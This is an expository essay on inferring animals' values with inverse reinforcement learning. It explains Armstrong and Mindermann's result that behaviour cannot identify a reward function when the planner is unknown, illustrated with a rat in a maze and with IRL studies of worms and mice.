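# Inferring what animals value from their behavior when their rationality is unknown

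## Rewards, planning and behavior: the basic model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for estimating what an agent values from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts with a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and searches for behavior that earns a high score. IRL does the reverse, searching for a reward function that would explain the behavior. Most of the work concerns robots and people, but animals were part of the program from the beginning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave as one purpose "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system", and a lecture at McGill University (2024) uses bee foraging and birdsong as examples.

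An animal's behavior depends both on what it values and on how well it perceives, remembers and plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot separate the two from behavior alone when we don't know how rational the agent is. They had humans in mind. The problem is harder for mice, because we can't ask a mouse what it values, and biologists know much less about how it chooses, how far ahead it looks and how often it errs.

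Neuroscientists and behavioral biologists still want animal reward functions, as compact descriptions of what drives an animal through a task. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow point out that most models of decision-making cover simple choices, such as those between two options, and they consider IRL promising for richer behavior, like a mouse finding its way through a maze. Zheng (2023) applied IRL to wild vervet monkeys looking for food. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimated rewards for mice that wandered around an arena where the experimenters offered no explicit reward. *MA-UITD* (2026) estimated rewards for pairs of mice that had to reach the same reward zone together. One mouse in a pair tended to lead and the other to follow, and as the distance between them shrank, the follower's estimated reward rose steeply while the leader's rose much less. Without prior knowledge,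 the researchers write, an animal's reward could depend on arbitrary features of the task, which leaves the inference "severely underconstrained", so they allowed it to depend only on where the two mice were and how far apart.

Welfare scientists want to know what matters to an animal so that people can provide it. Animals cannot tell them, so they rely on physiological signs and on what animals approach and avoid. Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, proposes that AI systems do much of this work. Ziesche argues that it is speciesist to leave animals out of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue goals compatible with the values of those they affect. The main proposal is to give AI systems the raw data of welfare science (vital signs, movements recorded by implanted chips, footage from camera traps and satellites) and have them infer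 the animals' values, possibly using IRL. The proposal uses raw data because people who want meat, milk or land are poor judges of what the data mean.

Ziesche recognizes that behavior can mislead us about what animals value, since they eat food that is bad for them and lick and scratch their wounds. He suggests that a capable enough system could work out an animal's long-term values and override such short-term preferences. This assumes the system can tell whether an animal licking its wound values licking more than healing or just fails to foresee the infection. More footage of animals licking wounds will not settle that question.

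### The model in words and symbols

A state is the animal's situation at one moment, including where it is, how hungry it is, and what it has just seen. In each state the animal can take one of several actions, and the environment then determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to each state s and action a, representing how much the animal values taking that action in that state. This number need not correspond to food or pleasure. The policy π specifies what the animal does in each state.

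Rewards come at different times, so the model also needs a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. A stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … at the start. An agent that planned perfectly would always choose the action that leads to the highest expected sum.

Real animals fall short of this, and the model needs a place to put the shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann put it in the planner, written p, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy:

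p(R) = π

The planner includes the animal's beliefs, foresight, memory, biases and random slips. Memory fits in because a state can include the animal's whole history. A planner-reward pair is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy π, and it is one candidate explanation of the behavior. The observer wants to infer the reward function R from π, but the planner is also unknown, so π alone does not determine R, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 does not determine either number.

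IRL methods avoid this problem by assuming p in advance. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), they traditionally assume a specific, known model of how rewards turn into behavior, such as perfect planning or nearly perfect planning with some noise in the choices. The estimate of R is only as good as that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, which no biologist does, so more recordings would not remove the ambiguity they describe.

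### A rat at a fork

Suppose a rat stands at a fork in a maze. The left arm holds one food pellet, one step away, and the right arm holds three pellets, four steps away. An observer watches the rat many times, and it always goes left.

Laboratories run experiments much like this one. *The hippocampus encodes delay and value information during delay-discounting decision making* describes mice that learned, in a T-shaped maze, to prefer the arm with more sugar pellets. The experimenters then lengthened the wait in that arm in stages, from 0 to 40 seconds, and the mice chose that arm less and less.

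The rat at the fork might go left because the left arm is dark. *Measuring Anxiety-Like Behaviors in Rodent Models of Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a standard test that uses a box with a bright part and a smaller dark part. Rodents prefer the dark part, though an urge to explore also draws them into the light. If the rat has γ = 0.9, the left pellet is worth 0.9 to it at the fork and the three right-hand pellets are worth 3 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.97. Darkness would have to be worth roughly 1.2 pellets for the rat to go left. On this account the rat plans perfectly well, and the observer has left darkness out of the reward function.

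Another possibility is that the rat cares only about pellets but discounts them steeply. The left arm is worth more if γ > 3γ⁴, which means γ³ < 1/3, or γ below about 0.69. At γ = 0.6, the left arm is worth 0.6 and the right arm 0.39. This calculation assumes that value shrinks by the same factor at every step, which is not true of hyperbolic discounting. It is also unclear whether impatience is part of what the rat values or a defect in how it pursues what it values.

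A rat with γ = 0.9 would also go left if it looked only three steps ahead, because the three pellets lie beyond its horizon and it compares one pellet with nothing. This is hard to distinguish from steep discounting, because both the short-sighted rat and the one with γ = 0.6 would switch to the right arm if it were shortened to three steps. Work on people also blurs the two ideas. *Approximate planning in spatial search* found that the models that best fitted people's searches through mazes all included a discount rate, and took this as evidence of a limited planning horizon.

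A false belief would also send the rat left. The rat may think the right arm is empty, but it need not be certain. With γ = 0.9, it will go left if it thinks the chance of finding the pellets is below about 46 percent. Experimenters know about this problem. In *A role for the midbrain reticular formation in delay-based decision making*, rats chose between a small reward after 3 seconds and one six times larger after 10, 20 or 40 seconds. The rats could not know at first how long the longer delay would be in each block of trials, so every block began with ten forced runs, five to each side, with the other arm out of reach.

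Finally, the rat may just turn left at forks. *Investigating habits* describes a test for this. Rats start in the south arm of a plus-shaped maze and learn to turn right, into the east arm, for food. The experimenter then starts them from the north arm. A rat that is heading for a place turns left, into the east arm again, while a rat that has learned a movement turns right, into the west arm, as over-trained animals may do. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, found that local turning rules largely explained how mice explored a maze with 63 junctions. Yet the thirsty mice also learned to run straight to a water port after about ten drinks, so a single animal can switch between following a turning rule and heading for a goal. Genzel (2021), in *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents*, warns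 that experimenters often guess the strategy wrong. For example, rodents that are supposed to remember where a hidden platform lies in a pool of water may instead learn its distance from the wall and swim in circles at that distance until they hit it.

Every explanation predicts that the rat will go left on the next run, but which one is right matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the rat. A helper might decide that three pellets are better than one and close the left arm, so that the rat has to walk on to the larger pile. The table gives the effect on the rat, measured by its own reward function in units of one immediate pellet. Impatience is counted as part of what the rat values.

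| The rat goes left because | Closing the left arm | What would help instead |
|---|---|---|
| it likes the dark (worth 1.5 pellets, γ = 0.9) | costs it 0.28 | darkening the right arm as well |
| it discounts steeply (γ = 0.6) | costs it 0.21 | leaving it alone, or shortening the right arm by a step |
| it looks three steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | gains it 1.07 | leading it to the right arm |
| it believes the right arm is empty (γ = 0.9) | gains it 1.07 | showing it the pellets |
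| it always turns left | could do either | swapping the piles, if it values pellets at all |

The usual measure of such losses is regret, the value lost under a given reward function compared with acting optimally for it. The short-sighted rat has a regret of 1.07 every time it turns left. The steep discounter has no regret until a helper mistakes it for the short-sighted rat and shuts the door. In the last row, the choice gives no information about the reward function, so the helper would have to learn what the rat values in some other way.

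### Three kinds of ambiguity

A reward function is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it to a set of candidates. Identifiability can fail for several reasons, two of which are much less serious than unknown rationality.

Rescaling the rewards, by multiplying them all by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the best action in any state of any environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. It is harmless for a single animal, but would matter for comparing one animal's gains with another's, because the numbers have no common unit.

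An observer may also be unable to tell what an animal values because they have watched it in too few environments. Amin and Singh, who suggest a mouse in a maze as one way to picture the problem, describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. The observer can never tell which is true while the walls stay the same. If new walls put x eleven steps away and y only four, and the agent then stops at y instead, the observer learns that y has value and roughly how much.

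*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result that the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002, that even when the observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the planner, a single policy fixes the reward function only up to a shift that depends on the state. For example, suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the rat at the fork gets a bonus of 0.9 for choosing the right arm, then gets a penalty of 1 on its next step. Discounted by one step, the penalty is worth 0.9 at the fork, so it cancels the bonus and the rat behaves as if neither existed. If a closed door then blocked the right arm, a rat with the hidden bonus would push at the door forever, collecting 0.9 each time and never reaching the penalty, while a rat without it would walk away.

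Changing the environment therefore exposes the difference. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a proof that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. Amin and Singh proved that if an experimenter can build any environment, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In principle, more experiments resolve this kind of ambiguity, although the cost of mazes and the rats' fatigue limit how many can be run.

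Those proofs assume that the observer knows how the animal plans. When the observer doesn't know this, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, watching the animal in more environments will not necessarily resolve the uncertainty. Experiments can still tell some of the explanations at the fork apart. If there are five pellets at the end of the right arm instead of three, the rat with γ = 0.6 switches to the right arm, because 5 × 0.6⁴ is about 0.65, which is more than 0.6, while the rat that looks three steps ahead still goes left. But this test works only if the observer assumes that the rat is one of these two kinds and that it plans the same way whatever the size of the pile. A rat that looks further ahead when it smells more food would also switch, even without steep discounting. Each new maze rules out some planner-reward pairs, but the pairs that remain still have quite different rewards.

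People can help an observer infer what they value by explaining their choices. Someone who went left can say that they thought the other way was empty, and though people are often wrong about their own motives, such a remark rules out many explanations. A rat can't say so if the helper at the fork has misread it. It can only run the maze again, and the observer has to assume some planner to interpret that run too.

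## Why any reward function fits any behavior

An observer who has no idea how the rat at the fork plans could try assuming nothing about its planner and letting the behavior decide. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this leaves every reward function possible. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is some planner p with

p(R) = π

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, which the definition of a planner allows. Then p returns π for R. For example, if the planner sends the rat left whatever the reward function, the rat's behavior fits the proposal that it loves electric shocks, and also the proposal that it wants only to be near the color blue.

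The rest of the theorem concerns an observer who has already assumed a particular planner. If that planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. An observer who assumes the wrong planner can therefore fit the behavior perfectly and see no sign of the error, which is how someone might mistake a short-sighted rat for an impatient one.

More data would not help, since the observer in the theorem already knows the whole policy, even for states that never come up. The same difficulty appears in the language of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains the behavior, the observer needs

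P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners and P(p) is how probable the observer thought each planner was beforehand. Without P(p), the left-hand side has no value. With it, the behavior eliminates the planner-reward pairs that don't fit, but the odds among those that do fit stay exactly where the observer first set them. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

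### The cost of acting on a guess

A cautious helper might accept all this and look for a course of action that does well enough whatever the rat values. Let σ be the helper's policy, V(σ, R) the total discounted reward it earns under R from some starting state, and V*(R) the most that any policy could earn from there. In these symbols, the regret of σ is

Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R)

Then for every policy σ,

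max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a paper on robots with unreliable reward signals. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the faulty signal is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS saw little new in Armstrong and Mindermann's version of the bound and advised them to emphasize their argument about simplicity more.

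The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R, which is also a valid reward function because Armstrong and Mindermann let rewards run from −1 to 1. It uses the R for which the best and worst policies have the furthest apart totals, M and m. If the helper's policy earns G under R, it earns −G under −R, where the best possible total is −m. Its regret is therefore M − G under R and G − m under −R. These add up to M − m, which is the largest regret any policy can have under any reward function, so at least one of them is at least half of that maximum.

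Suppose the helper decides which arm the rat enters at the fork, and the rat gets 1 in one arm and −1 in the other. Sending it into the wrong arm loses 2 in reward. A helper who tosses a coin loses 1 on average, whichever arm the rat prefers. That is half the worst loss, and no other method has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states and two possible reward functions, where the best hedge is to alternate between the states and lose half the attainable value under either reward function.

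The bound describes the worst case, not how likely that case is. A person who feeds a hungry rat is probably not harming it, but that judgment depends on beliefs about rats that the theorem leaves out. The theorem allows for a rat that wants to starve and doesn't treat it as less likely than any other. The helper can't avoid the problem by leaving the maze alone, because doing nothing is also a policy and has the same bound.

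### The degenerate pairs at the fork

Anyone who knows the policy can immediately write down some of the pairs that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three of these degenerate pairs, in which either the planner or the reward accounts for all of the behavior.

The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, and it is paired with the reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account the rat goes left the way a ball rolls downhill, without wanting anything, so nothing a helper does can be good or bad for it.

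The greedy planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward in the current state. The reward function paired with it, R_π, assigns 1 to whatever the animal actually does in each state and 0 to everything else. A rat that turns left at the fork and eats the pellet earns 1 for each action. Running into a wall would also earn 1 if the rat did it, so the rat can't make a mistake under this pair. Closing the left arm wouldn't hurt the rat, because a fork with a closed door is a different state, and whatever the rat does there also earns 1. A helper could harm the rat only by forcing it to do something it wouldn't have done.

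The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. It is paired with the reward function −R_π, which assigns −1 to whatever the rat does and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, the rat chooses each action because it hates that action. At every step it gets 1 less than it could have, which adds up to a discounted loss of 10 over an endless life if γ = 0.9. A helper who believed this would try to stop the rat from doing whatever it set out to do.

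The same trick with minus signs works on any pair, including sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats each reward function the way p treats its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and so the negated pair (−p, −R) always fits whenever (p, R) does. Take the rat that values pellets, has γ = 0.9 and looks three steps ahead. Its negation dislikes pellets and heads for whatever looks worst within three steps. The left arm has a nasty pellet in it, the right arm looks empty, and so it goes left.

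The table shows what each account implies for a helper who pushes the rat into the right arm once and then leaves it alone. The units are those of each account's own reward function.

| Account | Why the rat goes left | Pushing it to the right |
|---|---|---|
| indifferent planner, zero reward | it goes left whatever it values | makes no difference |
| greedy planner, R_π | going left is rewarding in itself | costs it 1 |
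| anti-greedy planner, −R_π | going left is the worst thing it can do | gains it 1 |
| looks three steps ahead, likes pellets | it doesn't see the larger pile | gains it 1.07 |
| the negation of that pair | it doesn't see the larger, nastier pile | costs it 1.07 |

Ordinary IRL has a solution similar to the greedy pair. Many methods assume softmax choice, where an animal picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that under this assumption the logarithm of the observed policy is a reward function that fits, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. If a rat goes left nine times out of ten, the estimator assigns log 0.9, or about −0.11, to going left and log 0.1, or about −2.30, to going right. Taking exponentials gives back 0.9 and 0.1. Because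 the exponentials add up to 1 in every state, every state is worth log 1 = 0, so future states don't affect the rat's choice.

Rawat and Rust also work out how far this estimate is from the true reward r:

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Here V is the true value of a state and s′ is the next state. The estimate for turning left includes everything the rat expects to find down the left arm. Because the observer knows the planner in this example, testing the rat in a second maze with different consequences can expose the error. If the planner is unknown, different behavior in the second maze only makes the rat's policy slightly longer, and we can write new degenerate pairs for the longer policy.

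### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit the same data, the usual response is to prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule makes learning possible despite many other impossibility results of this kind, so Armstrong and Mindermann checked whether it works here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. A thousand left turns in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly need a much longer program.

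Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy with little added complexity, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs can also be built from the policy with little added complexity. The indifferent pair combines a planner that returns the policy for every input with a reward of zero. The greedy pair combines a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs therefore can't be much more complex than the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity for any pair that fits.

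To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

1. attach the zero reward to a planner
2. attach the greedy planner to a reward function
3. apply a planner to a reward function
4. negate both halves of a pair
5. turn a policy into its indifferent planner
6. turn a policy π into the reward function R_π

We can chain these conversions to turn any pair that fits into each of the degenerate pairs or into its own negation. A programming language is "c-reasonable" if none of these conversions raises the complexity by more than c. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest pair that fits in complexity, because each can be made by converting that simplest pair (Proposition 7). The complexity of (−p, −R) is also within c of that of (p, R), because negating a pair twice gives back the original, so neither can be more than c above the other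 (Proposition 8).

If the simplest full account of a rat took 10,000 bits and c were 100, no degenerate pair would need more than 10,100. Whether a 100-bit difference is small depends on how we use it. People often turn simplicity into probability by halving a theory's weight for each extra bit, and under that rule 100 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10³⁰. If a sensible pair were the simplest, the rule could make it far more probable than a degenerate pair "within c" of it. The NeurIPS reviewer who wanted less emphasis on the bound raised a related worry about the submitted version of Armstrong and Mindermann, where the corresponding constant had no upper limit and could have been large. The final version requires only that c be "intuitively low enough". In most programming languages the search for the highest number is a short loop, so c is probably modest, but nobody has computed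 it for an actual animal.

The conclusion of Proposition 8 is harder to avoid. A program that searches for the highest total with pellets worth 1 is as long as one that searches for the lowest total with pellets worth −1. The program for the rat that likes pellets would be shorter only in a language whose word for "highest" is shorter than its word for "lowest", which would be an arbitrary feature of the language.

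Another idea is to count the programs' running time as well as their length. The greedy pair seems slow, because its planner evaluates R_π for every available action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy again. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add either the running time or its logarithm to the length of the programs. The indifferent pair does well on both, since its planner doesn't use the reward. To speed up the greedy pair, they let the planner read the reward function's source code. If the code has the form "run this policy and check whether the action matches", the planner runs the policy once and returns the resulting action. Otherwise it searches as before. This adds little to the length and removes nearly all the wasted time, although they only sketch the proof.

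Penalizing the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't work, because the zero reward is the simplest possible reward function and the greedy planner is about the simplest possible planner. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the two halves of the pair should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not combinations of them, such as one in which a rat wants nothing in the maze and values whatever it does in its cage.

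Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* retold the argument in plainer language. In a preface, Rohin Shah cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the many other complexity penalties used in machine learning, though he thought it suggested those would fail too.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann did not prove

The propositions show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but not that reasonable pairs are any further away. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair for a human is well above the minimum. A reasonable pair is one that agrees with human judgments about rationality. Most of their arguments for the conjecture are qualitative, they say, because formally defining a reasonable pair would come close to solving the original problem.

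Their evidence comes from human psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an effect called anchoring. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for every other bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail. The indifferent and greedy pairs have no regret anywhere, and the anti-greedy pair has the same regret at every step.

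People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite a study in which some participants, after hearing arguments, changed their minds about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior without finding one.

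None of this quite establishes the conjecture. A sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate a person's behavior, since the behavior is very complicated too, so what matters is how much complexity the pair adds to the policy. The best argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair contains information about both how the person behaves and where they go wrong, so it must be at least as complex as the two together. That is more complex than the policy alone, unless a short rule can derive the biases from the behavior. The NeurIPS reviewer at first considered this assumption unjustified, but raised the paper's score after Armstrong and Mindermann explained it.

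The sensible pair may still be the shortest program for the behavior. If so, "find the shortest program and read off the biases" would be the short rule that nobody has found. No computer can carry out that search in general, so philosophers' failure to find the answer is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Animals and simpler minds

The theorem, the bound and the two propositions also apply to animals, because they require only a set of states, a set of actions and a policy. Armstrong illustrates the problem of inferring values with an agent much simpler than any animal. It starts by repeatedly pressing button A, switches between A and button B whenever an outsider presses a switch, and shuts down after many turns. Even knowing its entire program, we could say that it values pressing A and the switch coerces it, that it values pressing B and the switch frees it from a constraint,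 or that it is perfectly rational throughout and the switch changes which button it enjoys.

Conjecture 9 may not hold for other animals, because the evidence for it is about people. Nobody has shown, for example, that a mouse has as many biases as we do. People on alignment forums have asked whether researchers should begin with values simpler than human ones, perhaps those of dolphins, cats, fish or amoebas, even though we lack the inside view of their minds that we have of our own. If a fish has a simple reward function and a simple planner, a search for simple explanations might find them.

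But a simpler animal also has a simpler policy, so its degenerate pairs are simpler too. We therefore have to compare the complexity of the true pair with that of the behavior it explains. At the fork, the behavior is a single turn, and "go left" is shorter than any program that mentions pellets, darkness or delay. An amoeba that moves toward a chemical gives us little more evidence, because the program for an amoeba that wants a higher concentration is about as long as the program for one that merely moves that way.

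Richer behavior is more promising. Suppose a maze has 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, an experimenter can put water at any dead end, and the mouse always knows where the water is. A list of the mouse's turns at each junction for each water position would have 63 × 64 = 4,032 entries. The rule "take the shortest route to the water" is far shorter, even with a map of the maze included. Conjecture 9 may well be false for this mouse, because the shortest program for its behavior probably contains a goal and a route planner. The indifferent pair would be slightly longer, because its planner would have to contain that same program plus a wrapper.

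That would be a real gain, and it means that the best subjects for this approach are animals that pursue few goals in many ways, rather than the simplest animals. But it wouldn't determine the sign of the reward, because a mouse that hates water and always does the worst thing it can by its own standards would take the same routes, and its program would be just as short. We could assume that animals don't systematically work against their own values. This assumption is very plausible, but it is normative, since the negated pair predicts exactly the same behavior and no experiment could refute it.

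Evolution also gives a general reason to doubt that the shortest program for an animal's behavior describes what happens inside the animal. *It's all in your head* (2026) quotes the biologist Francis Crick's warning that Occam's razor "can be a very dangerous implement in biology". Natural selection modifies existing structures, and a patched-up mechanism that works need not be elegant. A mouse might find water by combining several crude rules that together look like good planning in a laboratory maze.

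Part of the evidence for Conjecture 9 may carry over to animals, because it concerns the people who judge behavior more than the people who are judged. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that having a certain preference is an interpretation of an agent rather than a fact about the world. He suggests that evolution has given humans similar mental machinery for interpreting one another, so one interpretation feels natural and simple to us, though it would be complicated for a computer without that machinery. People have also applied it to the weather, he notes, and explained the weather as the work of angry gods. If a sensible account of a rat's preferences is one that people would find sensible, then it depends on complicated facts about people, even if the rat is simple.

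A commenter called Veedrac disagreed, arguing that some states are better than others for the one who has them, whatever model we choose. He compared preferences to temperature. We can number temperatures so that hotter things get higher numbers or lower ones, and someone who didn't know which scale was in use wouldn't know whether raising the number would heat a room. But some rooms are still hotter than others. This is a good reason to think that the difference between liking and hating pellets could be real and might leave signs inside the animal. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that an agent's internal algorithm can contain evidence that its policy lacks. But Veedrac's argument doesn't make the difference visible in behavior.

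Other commenters thought that a few obvious constraints would be enough to identify the right reward function. One had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, and he took this as enough to reject any theory on which he would rather have stabbed himself. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, since it takes at most one bit of information, but that a great many wrong ones are simpler than the right one. Someone who kept adding constraints until only the right one was left would in effect have written it by hand. The commenter was not convinced, because a good constraint can exclude many reward functions at once. Neither showed how many constraints would be needed. The number may be smaller for an animal with few goals than for a person.

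### Whether the argument proves too much

Every science has to choose among theories that fit the data equally well. Physics explains events by laws and initial conditions, and these can be degenerate too. For example, the universe could have begun as an empty void, with a single law that lists everything that happens afterwards. If such theories don't trouble physicists, perhaps degenerate pairs shouldn't trouble researchers who infer what rats value.

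In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong invents a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but that doesn't matter in practice, because anyone who used it would make the same predictions and build the same satellites. Two accounts of what someone wants can also make identical predictions, but people who act on them will do very different things. Commenters there discussed a man who drinks coffee every morning. He may want it, or he may wish he could manage without it, and a helper would have to decide whether to make him a cup. They also pointed out that people who avoid heroin would probably behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it, so a machine might conclude that avoiding it was a mistake.

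I think this reply succeeds only because the model separates prediction from value so sharply. Physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and they can't learn that from a law that merely lists events. But a policy already includes what the animal would do in all circumstances. Two pairs that fit the policy therefore give the same predictions of the rat's behavior in any possible maze, and differ only in which maze they imply would be best for the rat.

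Economists face the same problem in public policy. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) notes that scientists often use Occam's razor to choose among theories that fit the data, and writes that its relevance to decisions "is not evident". He recommends keeping every theory consistent with the data and with credible assumptions, and choosing actions with that whole set in mind. For the rat, this advice is good only if we make some assumptions. If every reward function stays in the set, the half-maximal bound applies and the helper can do no better than tossing a coin.

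### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a rigged language the true pair could be the one-symbol program "0", with every other pair extremely long, and their claims about simplicity would then be false. An object's complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. They propose that a reasonable language is one in which the six basic operations have short programs. A critic could object that they have picked the definition that makes their propositions true.

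The definition isn't very demanding, though, because a language in which it was complicated to apply a function, flip a sign or find the largest number in a list would be a strange one for describing planners. A critic who prefers a different language has to explain why. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another, so a preference for simplicity partly reflects background knowledge and assumptions about which structures are natural. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the view that such a preference amounts to assuming that the domain itself is simple, which would make any justification for it circular. It also considers whether the preference can be justified as a method without that assumption, but we may still learn nothing about what is good for a rat from a method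 that helps us predict its turns.

Even the most ambitious attempt at a neutral standard, the universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, has this difficulty. It favors patterns with short programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that it provides a foundation for Occam's razor, and describes the common view that no starting assumptions suit every circumstance. He also gives a short proof that no method of prediction can both run on a computer and learn every pattern that a computer can generate. For any method that runs on a computer, a computer can also generate a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the method assigns no higher probability than the alternative, and the method will never learn that sequence.

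A critic can defeat Propositions 7 and 8 by changing the language, but only by adding an assumption that did not come from the animal's behavior. For example, someone could design a language for describing animals in which hunger, fear and foraging were single words, which would make a program for a rat that wants food very short. But the designer would have chosen those words because they already believed that rats get hungry and want to eat.

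## What studies of worms and mice assume about planning

Researchers who estimate rewards from real animals choose the planner in advance, as is usual in IRL. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* that earlier estimates for flocking pigeons, migrating shearwaters, rats in a square arena and worms on a temperature gradient each assumed a single reward function for everything the animal did. Newer studies let the reward change over time, but much less often let the planner vary.

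### Worms on a temperature gradient

The roundworm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature it has been living at. It later heads for that temperature if it had plenty of food there, and moves away from it if it starved. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied how the worm steers. They raised worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 at a time in the middle of an agar plate, and tracked them for an hour. The temperature across the plate ran from 14 to 20, 17 to 23, or 20 to 26°C. Fed worms gathered around 20°C in all three temperature ranges.

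A worm doesn't know where it is on the plate, so Yamaguchi and colleagues described its state by two things it can sense: the temperature T and its rate of change dT. They already knew that nerve cells called AFD respond to the rate.

Their planner starts from the idea that a moving body tends to carry on as before. P(s′ | s) is the chance that a worm in state s would end up in state s′ if it made no effort to steer. Steering away from this passive movement has a cost, and the model assumes that the worm strikes the best possible balance between that cost and the rewards ahead. Its policy is then

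π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) · exp v(s′)

Here v(s′) is the total reward the worm can expect from s′ onward, minus the steering costs it will pay. A state worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as attractive, relative to passive movement. Once the researchers have estimated v from the tracks, the reward follows from

r(s) = v(s) − log Σ P(s′ | s) exp v(s′)

with the sum running over s′.

This planner makes no mistakes, so under the model a worm that wobbles on its way to 20°C is saving effort, and its regret is zero however crooked its path. The planner also counts all future rewards without discounting them, which is a strong assumption about an animal with about 300 neurons.

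For fed worms, the estimated value was highest at a steady 20°C. They favored warming below that temperature and cooling above it, which Yamaguchi and colleagues call directed migration. They also moved along lines of equal temperature, both at 20°C and at other temperatures, which is called isothermal migration. Starved worms still showed isothermal migration but not directed migration, and for them the estimated value dipped at 20°C.

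The researchers also studied worms that lacked particular nerve cells. Worms without ASI or AWC cells behaved much like normal ones. Worms without AFD cells moved toward the cold, and the estimated value they placed on a temperature rose steadily as the temperature fell. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that these worms aimed for lower temperatures but did so inefficiently. But they used the same kind of planner for every strain, so damage to a worm's senses could easily show up as a change in what it values. The worms without AFD may still have wanted 20°C but been unable to find it.

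Starvation raises the same problem. A worm starved at 20°C may have come to dislike that temperature, or it may want food as much as ever and have learned that there is none there. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that directed migration comes from learning to associate a temperature with food.

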